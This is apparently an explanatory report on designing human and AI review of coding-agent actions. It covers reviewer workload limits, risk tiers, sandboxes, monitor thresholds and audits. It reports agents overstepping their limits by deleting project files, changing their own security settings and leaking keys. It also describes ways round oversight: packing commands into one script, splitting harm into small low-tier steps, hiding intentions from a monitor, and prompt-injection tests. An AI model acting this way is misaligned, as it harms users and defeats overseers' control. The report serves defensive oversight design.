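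The American limit became more complicated in 2003, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an imaging system that picks out 22 fields on each slide for a person to check, and set its limit at 200 slides a day, according to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*. If any field looks abnormal, the person examines the whole slide. The trial behind the approval reported that one cytotechnologist averaged 230 slides a day, but nobody had actually screened that many in a day. The cytotechnologist had worked less than five hours a day at screening, and the trial scaled the figure up to eight. An organisation would make the same mistake if it timed its reviewers for one good hour and multiplied the result to set a daily limit.

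*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens as people speed up with this system. Three cytotechnologists worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, then about 15% faster for two weeks. Their average rose from 87 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. The share of smears they called abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. Colleagues re-examined every slide and found that the share of abnormal cases missed had risen from 3.8% to 7.0%, though this increase could be due to chance.

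The size of the fall is uncertain because the paper's figures do not quite agree. The counts for the three individuals imply 8.6% in the last phase, while the combined count implies 9.7%. The three people also knew that someone would check all their work, which may have made them less careful. But the share of their reported borderline smears that tested positive for a high-risk virus rose from 48% to 59%, which also suggests that they had changed how they judged and had stopped reporting the milder cases.

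Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three other people and a different imaging system. *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force* (Elsheikh, 2012) reports that the three people's average rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, while abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. Both studies found the same pattern, though they included only six people in total.

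Drawing on these and earlier studies, a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology recommended in 2011 that laboratories using imaging systems average no more than 70 slides a day per person, with at most seven hours of screening and compulsory breaks away from the microscope. A slide counts as half if the person checks only the selected fields, and as one and a half if it also needs a full examination. Someone who fully examines 20 slides out of 100 therefore reaches 70. The official limit is 100, counted the same way. Elsheikh (2015), who chaired the task force and had led one of its two main studies, called that limit too high for most people.

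Approval queues need similar weights, since a one-line command and a forty-step plan each count as one request. Limiting review minutes is simpler. A reviewer with 360 minutes might take 60 short requests at two minutes each and 12 long ones at twenty minutes each.

People can also do better relative to machines when they have more time. *Assessment of manual workload limits in gynecologic cytology*, a review of three large trials, found that automated screening did worse relative to human screeners for some abnormalities when the humans had at least six minutes a slide and no more than 50 slides a day. Likewise, if a company tests an AI classifier against hurried reviewers, part of the classifier's apparent advantage may come from the reviewers' lack of time.

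Reviewers still need limits when they use newer software. Hologic (2024), which sells an AI system for reading smears, tells laboratories to set a workload limit for each person who uses it. But Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, told a federal advisory committee that adjusting the limits alone was not enough, although almost any lower limit would be an improvement.

### Limit the reviewers or limit the agents

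The cytology rule limits how many smears each reviewer examines. A laboratory has little choice but to set the limit there, because it does not decide how many women have smears. An organisation that runs its own agents can also limit how many requests they submit, which has different effects from limiting how many each reviewer receives.

A limit on intake protects the reviewer's attention whatever the agents do. But if agents keep submitting 2,000 requests, a backlog builds up, and somebody will eventually be pressed to clear it. A limit on submissions stops the backlog from forming. With 100 agents and 450 reviews a day, each agent could submit four or five requests. This constrains whoever wants the agents' work, and gives them a reason to use fewer agents or set tasks that need less approval. At the company that He and colleagues studied, such a limit would have let volume grow about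 as fast as the number of reviewers, 1.5-fold instead of 3.1-fold. Many managers would find that unacceptable, but they would at least have had to decide whether to accept it.

Limiting the number of requests awaiting an answer may work better than a daily allowance, which an agent can use up by ten in the morning. If each agent may have only one open request, it cannot submit another until a person has dealt with the first, so the flow adjusts to the reviewers' pace without anyone having to forecast it. In the meantime, the agent can do other work that needs no approval.

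Agents and their users can get around both versions. An agent might pack thirty commands into one script and submit it as one request, which is why the weights matter. A user might switch to a mode that asks for no approval. The software that carries out actions therefore has to enforce any limit on submissions, so that an agent that has run out of requests cannot act.

Heavy users may need their own limits. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but less than 30% of the changes by contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". These contributors already received less review than others in early 2024, when the rate was about 50%, so AI does not explain the whole difference.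 A limit per person would still apply to them, whereas an average for the whole organisation could hide how little review they receive.

### Decide what happens to request 451

Once a reviewer reaches the limit, the system can hold the next request, refuse it, or let it go ahead unreviewed. This choice affects safety more than the exact limit does.

Take the 2,000 daily requests again. Suppose the reviewers pick 450 at random and catch 70% of the harmful ones among them.

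| Rule for the other 1,550 | Harmful requests stopped | Effect on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a reviewer | 70%, once someone reads them | The backlog grows by 1,550 a day |
| Refuse | 93% | More than three quarters do not run |
| Run unreviewed | 16% | No delay |

When reviewers are busy for an afternoon, it is best to let requests wait, but this cannot work when requests exceed capacity every day. After five days the backlog would be 7,750 requests, which would take more than three weeks to clear even if no more arrived. Waiting can also be dangerous if an agent stops halfway through a change and leaves a system broken. The software should check that a review slot is available before the agent begins such a task.

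Refusing requests that nobody has reviewed keeps the protection but blocks useful work. The message to the agent should make clear that nobody has judged its request and that it may try again later. The records should separate these refusals from those a reviewer decided on, or the review will look much stricter than it is.

Requests tend to go through unreviewed when nobody decides what should happen to them. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Letting requests through unreviewed can be sensible when they could do little harm, if the organisation decides beforehand which ones qualify and keeps a record. Used as a general rule, it removes most of the benefit of the limit. In the example, reviewers catch 70% of the harmful requests they read but read only 22.5% of all requests,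 so they catch about 16% of the harmful ones. If reviewers who spent 54 seconds on every request caught more than that, they would stop more harm than by reading a random 450 with care. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% and Yan's participants 59.6%, so either approach could stop more harm.

The cytology study supports the same point. Each person found about nine abnormal smears a day at the slower pace (10.4% of 87.8 slides) and nearly ten at the faster pace (8.3% of 118.5), despite a worse rate of detection. If laboratories reported every unread smear as normal, reviewers would have found more disease by working faster. The limit makes sense because laboratories have to examine every slide, so those above the limit are left for another day or another person.

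A limit on intake therefore needs either a rule that holds or refuses the excess requests, or a way of choosing the 450 that does much better than chance, such as sorting by risk or using a monitor. Either way, the software should refuse any request that nobody answers. If unanswered requests run automatically after an hour, more of them will run without review when the team is more overloaded.

### When the limit becomes a quota

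A limit of 90 requests a day can easily become a target. A reviewer who has spent an hour on one difficult plan then has to rush through the rest to reach 90, which is what the limit was meant to prevent.

The US regulation sets 100 slides as an absolute maximum and forbids laboratories from using that number as a performance target. According to Elsheikh, some laboratories still encouraged staff to meet "productivity expectations", which are usually legal because they vary from person to person and set no daily minimum.

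People can also create a quota for themselves. In the study by Elsheikh and colleagues, the researchers told the three cytotechnologists that there was no mandatory number of slides, but the three set themselves one anyway. Two of them worked with a timer. They stopped looking beyond the 22 selected fields, ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide, and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. In interviews afterwards, they said they had come to see their main task as screening as many slides as possible and felt guilty about thinking less about the patients. They finished each day's smears before the shift ended, so they had not needed to hurry.

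An organisation can make this less likely by what it measures and rewards. Managers should not rank or pay reviewers by the number of requests they complete. A reviewer who completes 50 requests instead of 90 because they were hard should not have to explain the difference. Managers should instead discuss each reviewer's catch rate on planted cases and, when it falls, lower that reviewer's limit without penalty.

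## Sort requests by the harm they could do

If agents submit 2,000 requests a day and five reviewers can handle only 360, the organisation needs a way to choose which ones they see. It can use risk tiers, which are rules set before any agent starts work. The organisation decides which kinds of action could do serious harm, and only requests for those actions go to a person.

The overall catch rate then depends on the rules as well as on the reviewers:

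catch rate = share of harmful requests that the rules block or contain + share they escalate × reviewers' catch rate

Suppose 10 of the 2,000 requests are harmful. The rules block one of them, send seven to reviewers along with 293 harmless requests, and let two run. If reviewers catch 70% of the harmful requests they see, they stop 4.9 on average, which brings the total stopped to 5.9 out of 10, or 59%. The same reviewers would stop about 13% if they read 360 requests at random and the rest ran. Harmful requests also make up 2.3% of what reviewers read instead of 0.5%, which should make them a little easier to notice. But reviewers never see the two harmful requests that the rules let through, so training or rest can't raise this organisation's catch rate above 80%.

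### Judge the effect, not the command

Lists of dangerous commands are an unreliable way to define tiers, though most coding agents come with one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains why. An organisation that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, must also block `unlink`, `find -delete`, a line of Python and countless other ways of doing the same thing. A single command can also have many effects. `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation, but it runs whatever code the file contains.

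Tiers should therefore depend on what an action would do. Five questions cover most of it.

- Can anyone undo it? Anthropic grades harm by agents from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.
- How far does it reach? Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where an agent did harm or someone demonstrated an attack, 42% of cases reached beyond the project the agent was working on.
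- Does it affect outsiders? An email to a customer or a payment to a supplier involves someone who never agreed to the agent's mistakes.
- How sensitive is the data? Reading a bank record changes nothing, so it looks harmless on most other counts. Yan therefore rates the sensitivity of data separately from the type of action.
- Is it new? OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a simple rule for the company's own use of Codex, its coding agent. The agent may contact expected internet destinations, may not contact unwanted ones, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

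The harm a request could do can depend on details that the command leaves out. Uploading code to a team's private store is routine, but it becomes a leak if the store is public. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks where the code is going before the upload runs.

An action should go in the strictest tier that any of the answers points to, and an action that nobody has classified should go to a person. Yan built a similar prototype, in which a language model reads the description of each tool an agent can use and labels its effects. Yan then simulated a ban on each type of action, using 120 tools chosen partly because they were ambiguous or high-stakes. With the model's labels, the bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Sending the labels the model was least confident about to a person reduced this to 11%, but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Someone who knows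 the tools should therefore check the labels, starting with the tools that agents use most.

### Ten actions in four tiers

Each tier needs one outcome, and four are enough for most organisations: the action runs, it runs inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses an agent can reach), it goes to a reviewer, or the agent is blocked from taking it. A person with a good reason can still take a blocked action themselves. For example, Anthropic's auto mode classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

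Take the engineer whose agent is speeding up a nightly data job.

| Action | What decides the tier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Read the job's source code | Changes nothing, no sensitive data | Run |
| Look up an error on the approved documentation site | Known destination, no data sent | Run |
| Upload the new code to a branch of the team's private store | Known destination, easy to undo | Run |
| Rewrite a slow query in a copy of the code | Easy to undo, affects only the copy | Sandbox |
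| Run the tests | Executes code that nobody has read | Sandbox |
| Download a package from an unfamiliar site | New source | Escalate |
| Delete old results on a shared server | Hard to undo, other teams may need them | Escalate |
| Email the data supplier to ask for smaller files | Reaches an outsider, cannot be recalled | Escalate |
| Post an error report with customer names on a public site | Sensitive data, permanent | Never |
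| Change its own permission settings | Removes the other checks | Never |

The last action needs its own rule, even though it would do well on all five questions because it is a small, local change that anyone can reverse. Zhong and colleagues found cases in which agents had changed their editor's security settings. The agents could do this because their tools let them write to any file in the project.

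The deletion could move down a tier if the agent archived the folder for a month instead. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, one expert argued that doctors should treat a drug interaction as more severe when an easy alternative exists, because there is less reason to accept the risk. By the same reasoning, a reviewer has little reason to approve a permanent deletion when archiving would be enough.

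These tiers would still miss some failures. For example, the agent could make the job finish sooner by skipping half the data, which would take only an ordinary edit in a sandbox. Someone would have to notice the missing data when checking the result.

### People agree more about effects than about risk

Yan had three people independently label the same 120 tools, and they agreed closely about what each tool could do, scoring 0.88 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is full agreement. People agree much less about what an agent should be allowed to do. *Let the Agent Do It?* surveyed 115 software practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 23% would never let an agent delete files, and another 69% were less willing to allow it than other actions but didn't rule it out. More than half (56%) would never grant an agent full administrator rights.

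Even one person can want two requests of the same kind handled differently. Before Yan's participants wrote rules for an assistant, they said how they would want it to handle two examples from each of four categories, such as spending money. In 66 of 140 pairs, the participant gave different answers. Turan's simulated reviewers also agreed only moderately about which actions were risky.

Several people should first describe an action's effects independently. If their descriptions differ, they probably need to find out more about the tool. One named person, preferably someone who would have to deal with the damage, should then set the action's tier. Otherwise whoever is on duty will decide, and the same deletion may be approved one day and rejected the next.

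The owner should not rely too much on the intuition that read-only access is safer. An agent has to read a secret before it can leak it, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied. Yet 98% of the survey respondents were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.

### Put routine work in a sandbox

By default, Codex can read files, edit files in one chosen folder and run local commands, all without network access. It asks for approval to do anything outside this sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of its use inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. If the 2,000 daily requests had the same mix, 144 would reach a person, well below the 360 that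 five reviewers can handle.

The true saving may be smaller, because the snapshot compares a sandbox with asking about every action, which few tools do. Trębacz and colleagues also note that the ratio depends on the work and the settings. They report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often in its newer mode than under manual approval. Both modes include the sandbox, so most of that reduction comes from an AI reviewer that decides the 720 cases in place of a person.

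A sandbox protects only what is outside it. Zhong and colleagues found agents that deleted project files they had permission to change, and others that leaked passwords or keys available inside the sandbox. Agents should therefore work on copies of files, and credentials they don't need should stay outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model that hides its intentions could act inside the sandbox without the reviewer ever seeing it.

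Sandboxes can also be too strict. Zhong and colleagues report that some blocked test suites and ordinary builds. The software then offered to run the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users turned the sandbox off. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the newer mode, advises organisations to adjust the boundary when many ordinary actions run into it, for instance by adding one folder where the agent may write.

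### Two hospitals, one with tiers

The closest test of whether tiers reduce fatigue comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the ordering software shows a warning, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared 71,350 warnings at two academic medical centres over a year from February 2004. Both centres used the same service to detect interactions, but only one centre sorted its warnings by severity. It displayed each tier differently and did not let doctors override the most severe warnings.

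| Warnings that doctors accepted | Hospital with tiers | Hospital without tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |
| All | 29% | 10% |

The 100% doesn't measure attention, because doctors could not go ahead with those orders. It does show the effect of a "never" tier, since doctors without one overrode about two thirds of the most severe warnings. The moderately severe warnings are better evidence about fatigue, because doctors at both hospitals could dismiss them. Doctors at the hospital with tiers accepted these warnings nearly three times as often. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide that appears to present the same comparison, suggests that fewer interruptions left doctors less tired of warnings.

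Other explanations are possible, because the study didn't assign the hospitals at random and they may have differed in their doctors, patients or other software. The study also didn't compare either hospital before and after it introduced tiers. The acceptance rate isn't a catch rate, because a doctor can be right to dismiss a warning. Even with tiers, doctors dismissed 71% of the moderately severe warnings.

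A severe label does little by itself to make people heed a warning. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 warnings labelled "very severe" at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88% of them. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for half of the warnings. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3% of cases, so many of the warnings were probably false alarms that doctors reasonably overrode.

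The same could happen to an approval queue. A monthly list could show which rules send reviewers the most requests and how many of those requests reviewers refuse. A rule that has sent them 500 requests, all harmless, is probably too broad, though reviewers should be tested with planted harmful requests to confirm that they would notice a real one.

### People asked to be asked, then said yes

Yan's experiment is less encouraging about tiers. Its 113 participants were in three groups, and all supervised the same 18 actions in a simulated day, 7 of which were overreach. One group judged every action. For the second group, a language model had decided in advance which actions could run without approval. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing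 private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Group | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Saw prompts chosen by a model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The model sorted the actions well, escalating all seven that went beyond the task and only three others. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts in the second group, compared with 39% in the first. People in the second group had fewer requests to read, but they still approved 46% of the overreaching actions and were no better at refusing them than the first group.

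The third group's rules sorted far fewer actions than they could have. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the group's 245 chances to stop overreach, the rules blocked the action in 31, allowed it in 15 and sent the other 199 back to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199 (66.8%), whereas people who judged every action approved 40.3%.

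Choosing "ask" explains why the decisions came back to people, but not why they then approved so many. The groups' approval rates aren't fully comparable, because people in the third group saw prompts only in categories where they had chosen "ask", and those who chose "never" may have been the most cautious. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 39.6% also includes everything the group's "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt protected by them, but this is a guess, because Yan did not collect participants' reasons.

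Every request for private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without asking anyone or hindering the task. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never", while 23 chose "ask". They could not know which requests would come, but an organisation with records of past requests can predict them better. If reviewers have rightly refused nearly every request of some kind, it belongs under "never". If a kind of request has never done harm and could do little, it can run without review or go into a sandbox. Yan suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, software should show them examples of what it would send back to them, and how often.

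Assignment to the groups was only partly random. Of the 35 people in the third group, 19 came from a later round of recruitment for that group alone. Among the 94 participants from the first, randomised round, the rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than people who judged every action, but that round had only 16 rule-writers. In the full sample, the gap between the rule-writers and the group with model-chosen prompts was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

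The day was also too short to test whether tiers reduce fatigue. People who judged every action spent less than two and a half minutes on all 18 prompts, which is unlikely to tire anyone, whereas Anthropic reported its lowest catch rate after 50 or more prompts. Yan's experiment therefore shows that people may approve harmful requests even when the queue is well sorted, but not how much sorting helps someone who would otherwise face hundreds of requests.

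### Tiers loosen with use

Even good tiers tend to loosen, because each prompt gives users a reason to write a rule that stops it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. It says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files, send data or start other programs. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. In addition, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

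Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. One settings file always allowed a command that started another copy of the agent without restrictions. Both companies offer automated review as the alternative to these prompts, so they have an interest in showing that prompts fail. Some of the rules may also be sensible, for instance on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

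Loose permission settings are common when agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of such damage, mostly from GitHub, dated February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of them, one cause was that the user had let the agent act without asking. One person turned off delete protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another 31, the approval prompt did not show enough for the user to judge the command. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly permanent.

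We can't tell from these figures how often agents cause damage. People are more likely to report a wiped drive than a session in which nothing went wrong, and 83 of the reports describe weaknesses that were not shown to have hurt anyone. An AI agent also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed it.

Familiarity also weakens individual judgement. A third of respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and some interviewees paid less attention when they knew the agent was in a sandbox. Paying less attention is reasonable for actions the sandbox contains, but less so for requests to leave it.

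Organisations can slow this decline by making exceptions expire and by letting only the owner of the tiers renew them. Software can also ignore exceptions that are too broad, as Anthropic's auto mode does with any rule broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, which runs a Rust program's tests. But even a narrow rule allows a command without limiting what the command does. Zhong and colleagues describe how building a Rust project can run a hidden script from a malicious component that reads the user's private key. `cargo test` also builds the project, so the rule is safe only inside a sandbox that holds no keys.

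Planted cases can test the sorting rules as well as the reviewers. If a fake deletion request that should have gone to a person goes through without one being asked, somebody has probably widened a rule about which requests can skip review.

### Harm in small pieces

An agent can also do harm through a series of actions that each belong in a low tier. Suppose it reads an error log that contains customers' addresses, copies some lines into a test file and uploads the file to a code store that the team shares with a contractor. The log looks like ordinary project data, the edit affects only a copy and the upload goes to a known destination, but together these steps give customer data to an outsider, perhaps without any bad intent. Similarly, if purchases under $30 need no approval, an agent can spend $1,000 without approval by buying forty $25 items.

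The organisation can deal with the purchases by limiting the total an agent may spend, delete or send in a day, and escalating any action that would exceed the limit. For data, the software can keep track of what an agent has read. Once the agent has opened a file with customer details, all its outgoing messages and uploads move to the escalation tier until the task ends. This will cause more false alarms, because most of those messages won't contain the details.

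When an agent changes files, a reviewer can look at the combined result instead of each step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. At the end of a session, the user sees a list of every file the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, and makes one decision about them. The agent can also inspect the effects of each command and undo them.

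In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but YoloFS still held them back for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to step in less. The tests don't show whether a busy user would spot the harmful changes in those 3 tasks in a long list, especially since they had seemed plausible to the agent.

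This approach works only for changes that software can hold back. Software can't undo an agent reading a password or making a payment, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens sensitive files. An agent that spread a leak over ten sessions could also get past a review that covers one session at a time. To catch it, the organisation would have to keep totals and records of the sensitive data agents have read across all sessions and agents working on the task.

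## Let a weaker AI choose what people see

A rule written in advance treats every deletion on a shared server alike, whether the folder holds old test results or the only copy of last year's accounts. An AI monitor can sometimes tell the two apart, because it reads the request and the steps that led to it. People then see mainly the requests the monitor scores as most dangerous. Monitors tend to be weaker than the agents they supervise, partly because a model that reads everything has to be cheap to run.

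### From a score to a queue

The process has four steps.

1. An agent submits a request.
2. The monitor gives it a score for how likely it is to do harm.
3. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the software sends the request to a reviewer.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the request runs, except that reviewers audit a random sample of these requests.

The combined catch rate is

catch rate = (share of harmful requests flagged × reviewers' catch rate on flagged requests) + (share not flagged × audit rate × reviewers' catch rate on audited requests)

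The second part counts only if audited requests wait for an answer, because an audit after the action has run can reveal a miss but can't stop the action.

In the earlier example, the organisation has 2,000 requests a day, 10 of them harmful, and five reviewers who can handle 360 and catch 70% of the harmful requests they see. It can set the monitor's threshold high or low and use any remaining reviews for audits. The monitor's figures here are invented.

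| Threshold | Monitor flags | Harmful share of flagged requests | Reviews left for audits | Harmful requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 harmful, 40 harmless | 13% | 314 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 harmful, 199 harmless | 3.9% | 153 | 57% |
| Low | 9 harmful, 351 harmless | 2.5% | 0 | 63% |

At the medium threshold, the calculation is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.085 × 0.7, or about 0.57. Harmful requests make up 0.5% of all requests but 3.9% of the flagged ones, so reviewers see them nearly eight times as often as they would in a random sample. This should help reviewers notice them, since people miss rare targets more often than common ones. In research from 2025, people also did better on pre-flagged cases than on all cases.

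The low threshold looks best partly because the table uses the same 70% catch rate for reviewers at every threshold. Reviewers may catch a smaller share as the queue grows and harmful requests become rarer in it. If their catch rate fell to 60% at the low threshold, they would stop 54% of all harmful requests, fewer than at the medium threshold. An organisation should therefore test several thresholds with planted cases and compare the combined catch rates.

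### Audits find misses slowly

At the medium threshold, 153 audits a day add only about one percentage point to the catch rate. Audits are more useful for discovering kinds of harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, but this takes time. With two harmful requests among the 1,793 that the monitor did not flag, reviewers auditing 40 unflagged requests a day would come across one about every 22 days.

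A clean record is also weak evidence. If reviewers check *n* random unflagged requests and find none harmful, the true share of harmful requests could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean audits, up to about 0.3% of unflagged requests could be harmful, or about five a day, compared with the eight the monitor flags. This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every harmful request they see.

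People probably catch a smaller share of the dangerous commands that the classifier allows than of those it blocks. Anthropic's paid testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The testers did not know what the classifier had decided, so the commands it allowed were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too. An organisation that uses the same human catch rate in both parts of the formula will probably overestimate how many dangerous commands its audits stop.

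In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) gives a related example in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 points. Jarmak suggests instead sampling equal numbers of routine, borderline and defective items, then reweighting the results. Auditors don't know beforehand which requests are harmful, but they can check more of those that scored just below the threshold and reweight the results in the same way. Part of the sample should stay random, because the monitor may give a harmful request a score close to zero.

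Planted cases measure the monitor's misses much faster than random audits do, but random audits are still necessary because nobody can plant a kind of harm they haven't thought of. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends taking past cases, working out the right answers with enough time and resources, and comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal load. It also recommends reserving a share of decisions for people, to keep them engaged and maintain their skills. This matters more as the monitor improves and sends people fewer requests, because those who see only a few a week get little practice.

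### A person can make a good detector worse

If the monitor at the medium threshold automatically blocked every request it flagged, it would stop 80% of the harmful requests. If it instead sends flagged requests to reviewers who catch 70% of the harmful ones among them, the process stops only 56%, because the reviewers approve some requests that the monitor rightly flagged. Reviewers who judge only flagged requests can't raise the catch rate above the monitor's own and will usually lower it.

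If Anthropic's testers could have released commands the classifier blocked, and had answered as they did in the study, only 13% of the dangerous commands would have stayed blocked, compared with 89% for the classifier alone. The real drop would probably be smaller, because people would presumably look harder at a command that came with a warning.

Reviewers are still useful for releasing harmless requests that the monitor blocks. At the medium threshold, it blocks 199 of these a day, and reviewers who wrongly refuse 1% of them would release 197. They would also let through an average of 2.4 harmful requests, so their review is worthwhile only if one harmful action does less harm than about 82 needless refusals. That might be true of edits to a draft, but probably not of deletions from a production database.

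Organisations can also make overrides narrow. In Codex's Auto-review mode, a second AI agent decides when Codex may leave its sandbox. If it denies an action, the user can approve one retry. According to OpenAI, the approval covers only that exact action, and the agent still reviews the retry and can refuse it again if the organisation's policy forbids users to overrule that kind of denial.

### Claude Code blocks first and asks later

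Claude Code's auto mode avoids most human overrides by sending the agent back to find another way when an action is blocked. File reads, searches and edits inside the project run without a check, while most other actions go to a classifier. When Anthropic explained the design in March 2026, the classifier ran in two stages on Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized Claude model. A fast filter first answered yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reconsidered it with step-by-step reasoning and made the final decision.

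| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that the agent takes to help the user but that goes beyond what the user authorised. In the second stage, a model instead of a person overrules the fast filter, which is the more sensitive detector. This removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many overeager actions as the fast filter alone. The miss rate of 17% is based on only 52 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

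After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry and takes none of a person's time. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic returns the session to manual approval. The most suspicious sessions therefore go to users who, on average, approve 97% of prompts, though people may pay more attention when prompts suddenly reappear. If no user is present, the software ends the process instead. An organisation could reasonably end attended sessions too, and have someone find out why the agent kept getting blocked.

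### Fewer harmful sessions, among those flagged

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the model found an action that scored 7 or more on a ten-point harm scale and that the user had not explicitly requested.

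These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode does harm. If the same number of sessions in each mode did serious damage, say six, and the safety systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in all, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic doesn't give the counts that would rule this out. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or given their agents different work. The comparison is encouraging, but randomly assigning users to each mode would give much stronger evidence that the classifier reduced the harm.

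Two outside tests avoid some of these problems. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, put synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

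If the miss rate on the unseen attacks also started at 12%, those two changes would have brought it to about 8%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% does not apply to ordinary work. The miss rate there could be higher, because an openly malicious command can be easier to recognise than an overeager one, and an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions.

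The other test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, used prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in a web page or file to try to take over an agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same models without auto mode, so the test could show very little of what the classifier added. The benefit was clearer for OpenAI's Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time under Auto-review. The second agent therefore stopped roughly two thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

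### Codex asks a second agent

In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions needed to leave the sandbox. The AI reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. It therefore interrupted the user 3 times instead of 720, which is consistent with the roughly 200-fold reduction that Trębacz and colleagues report.

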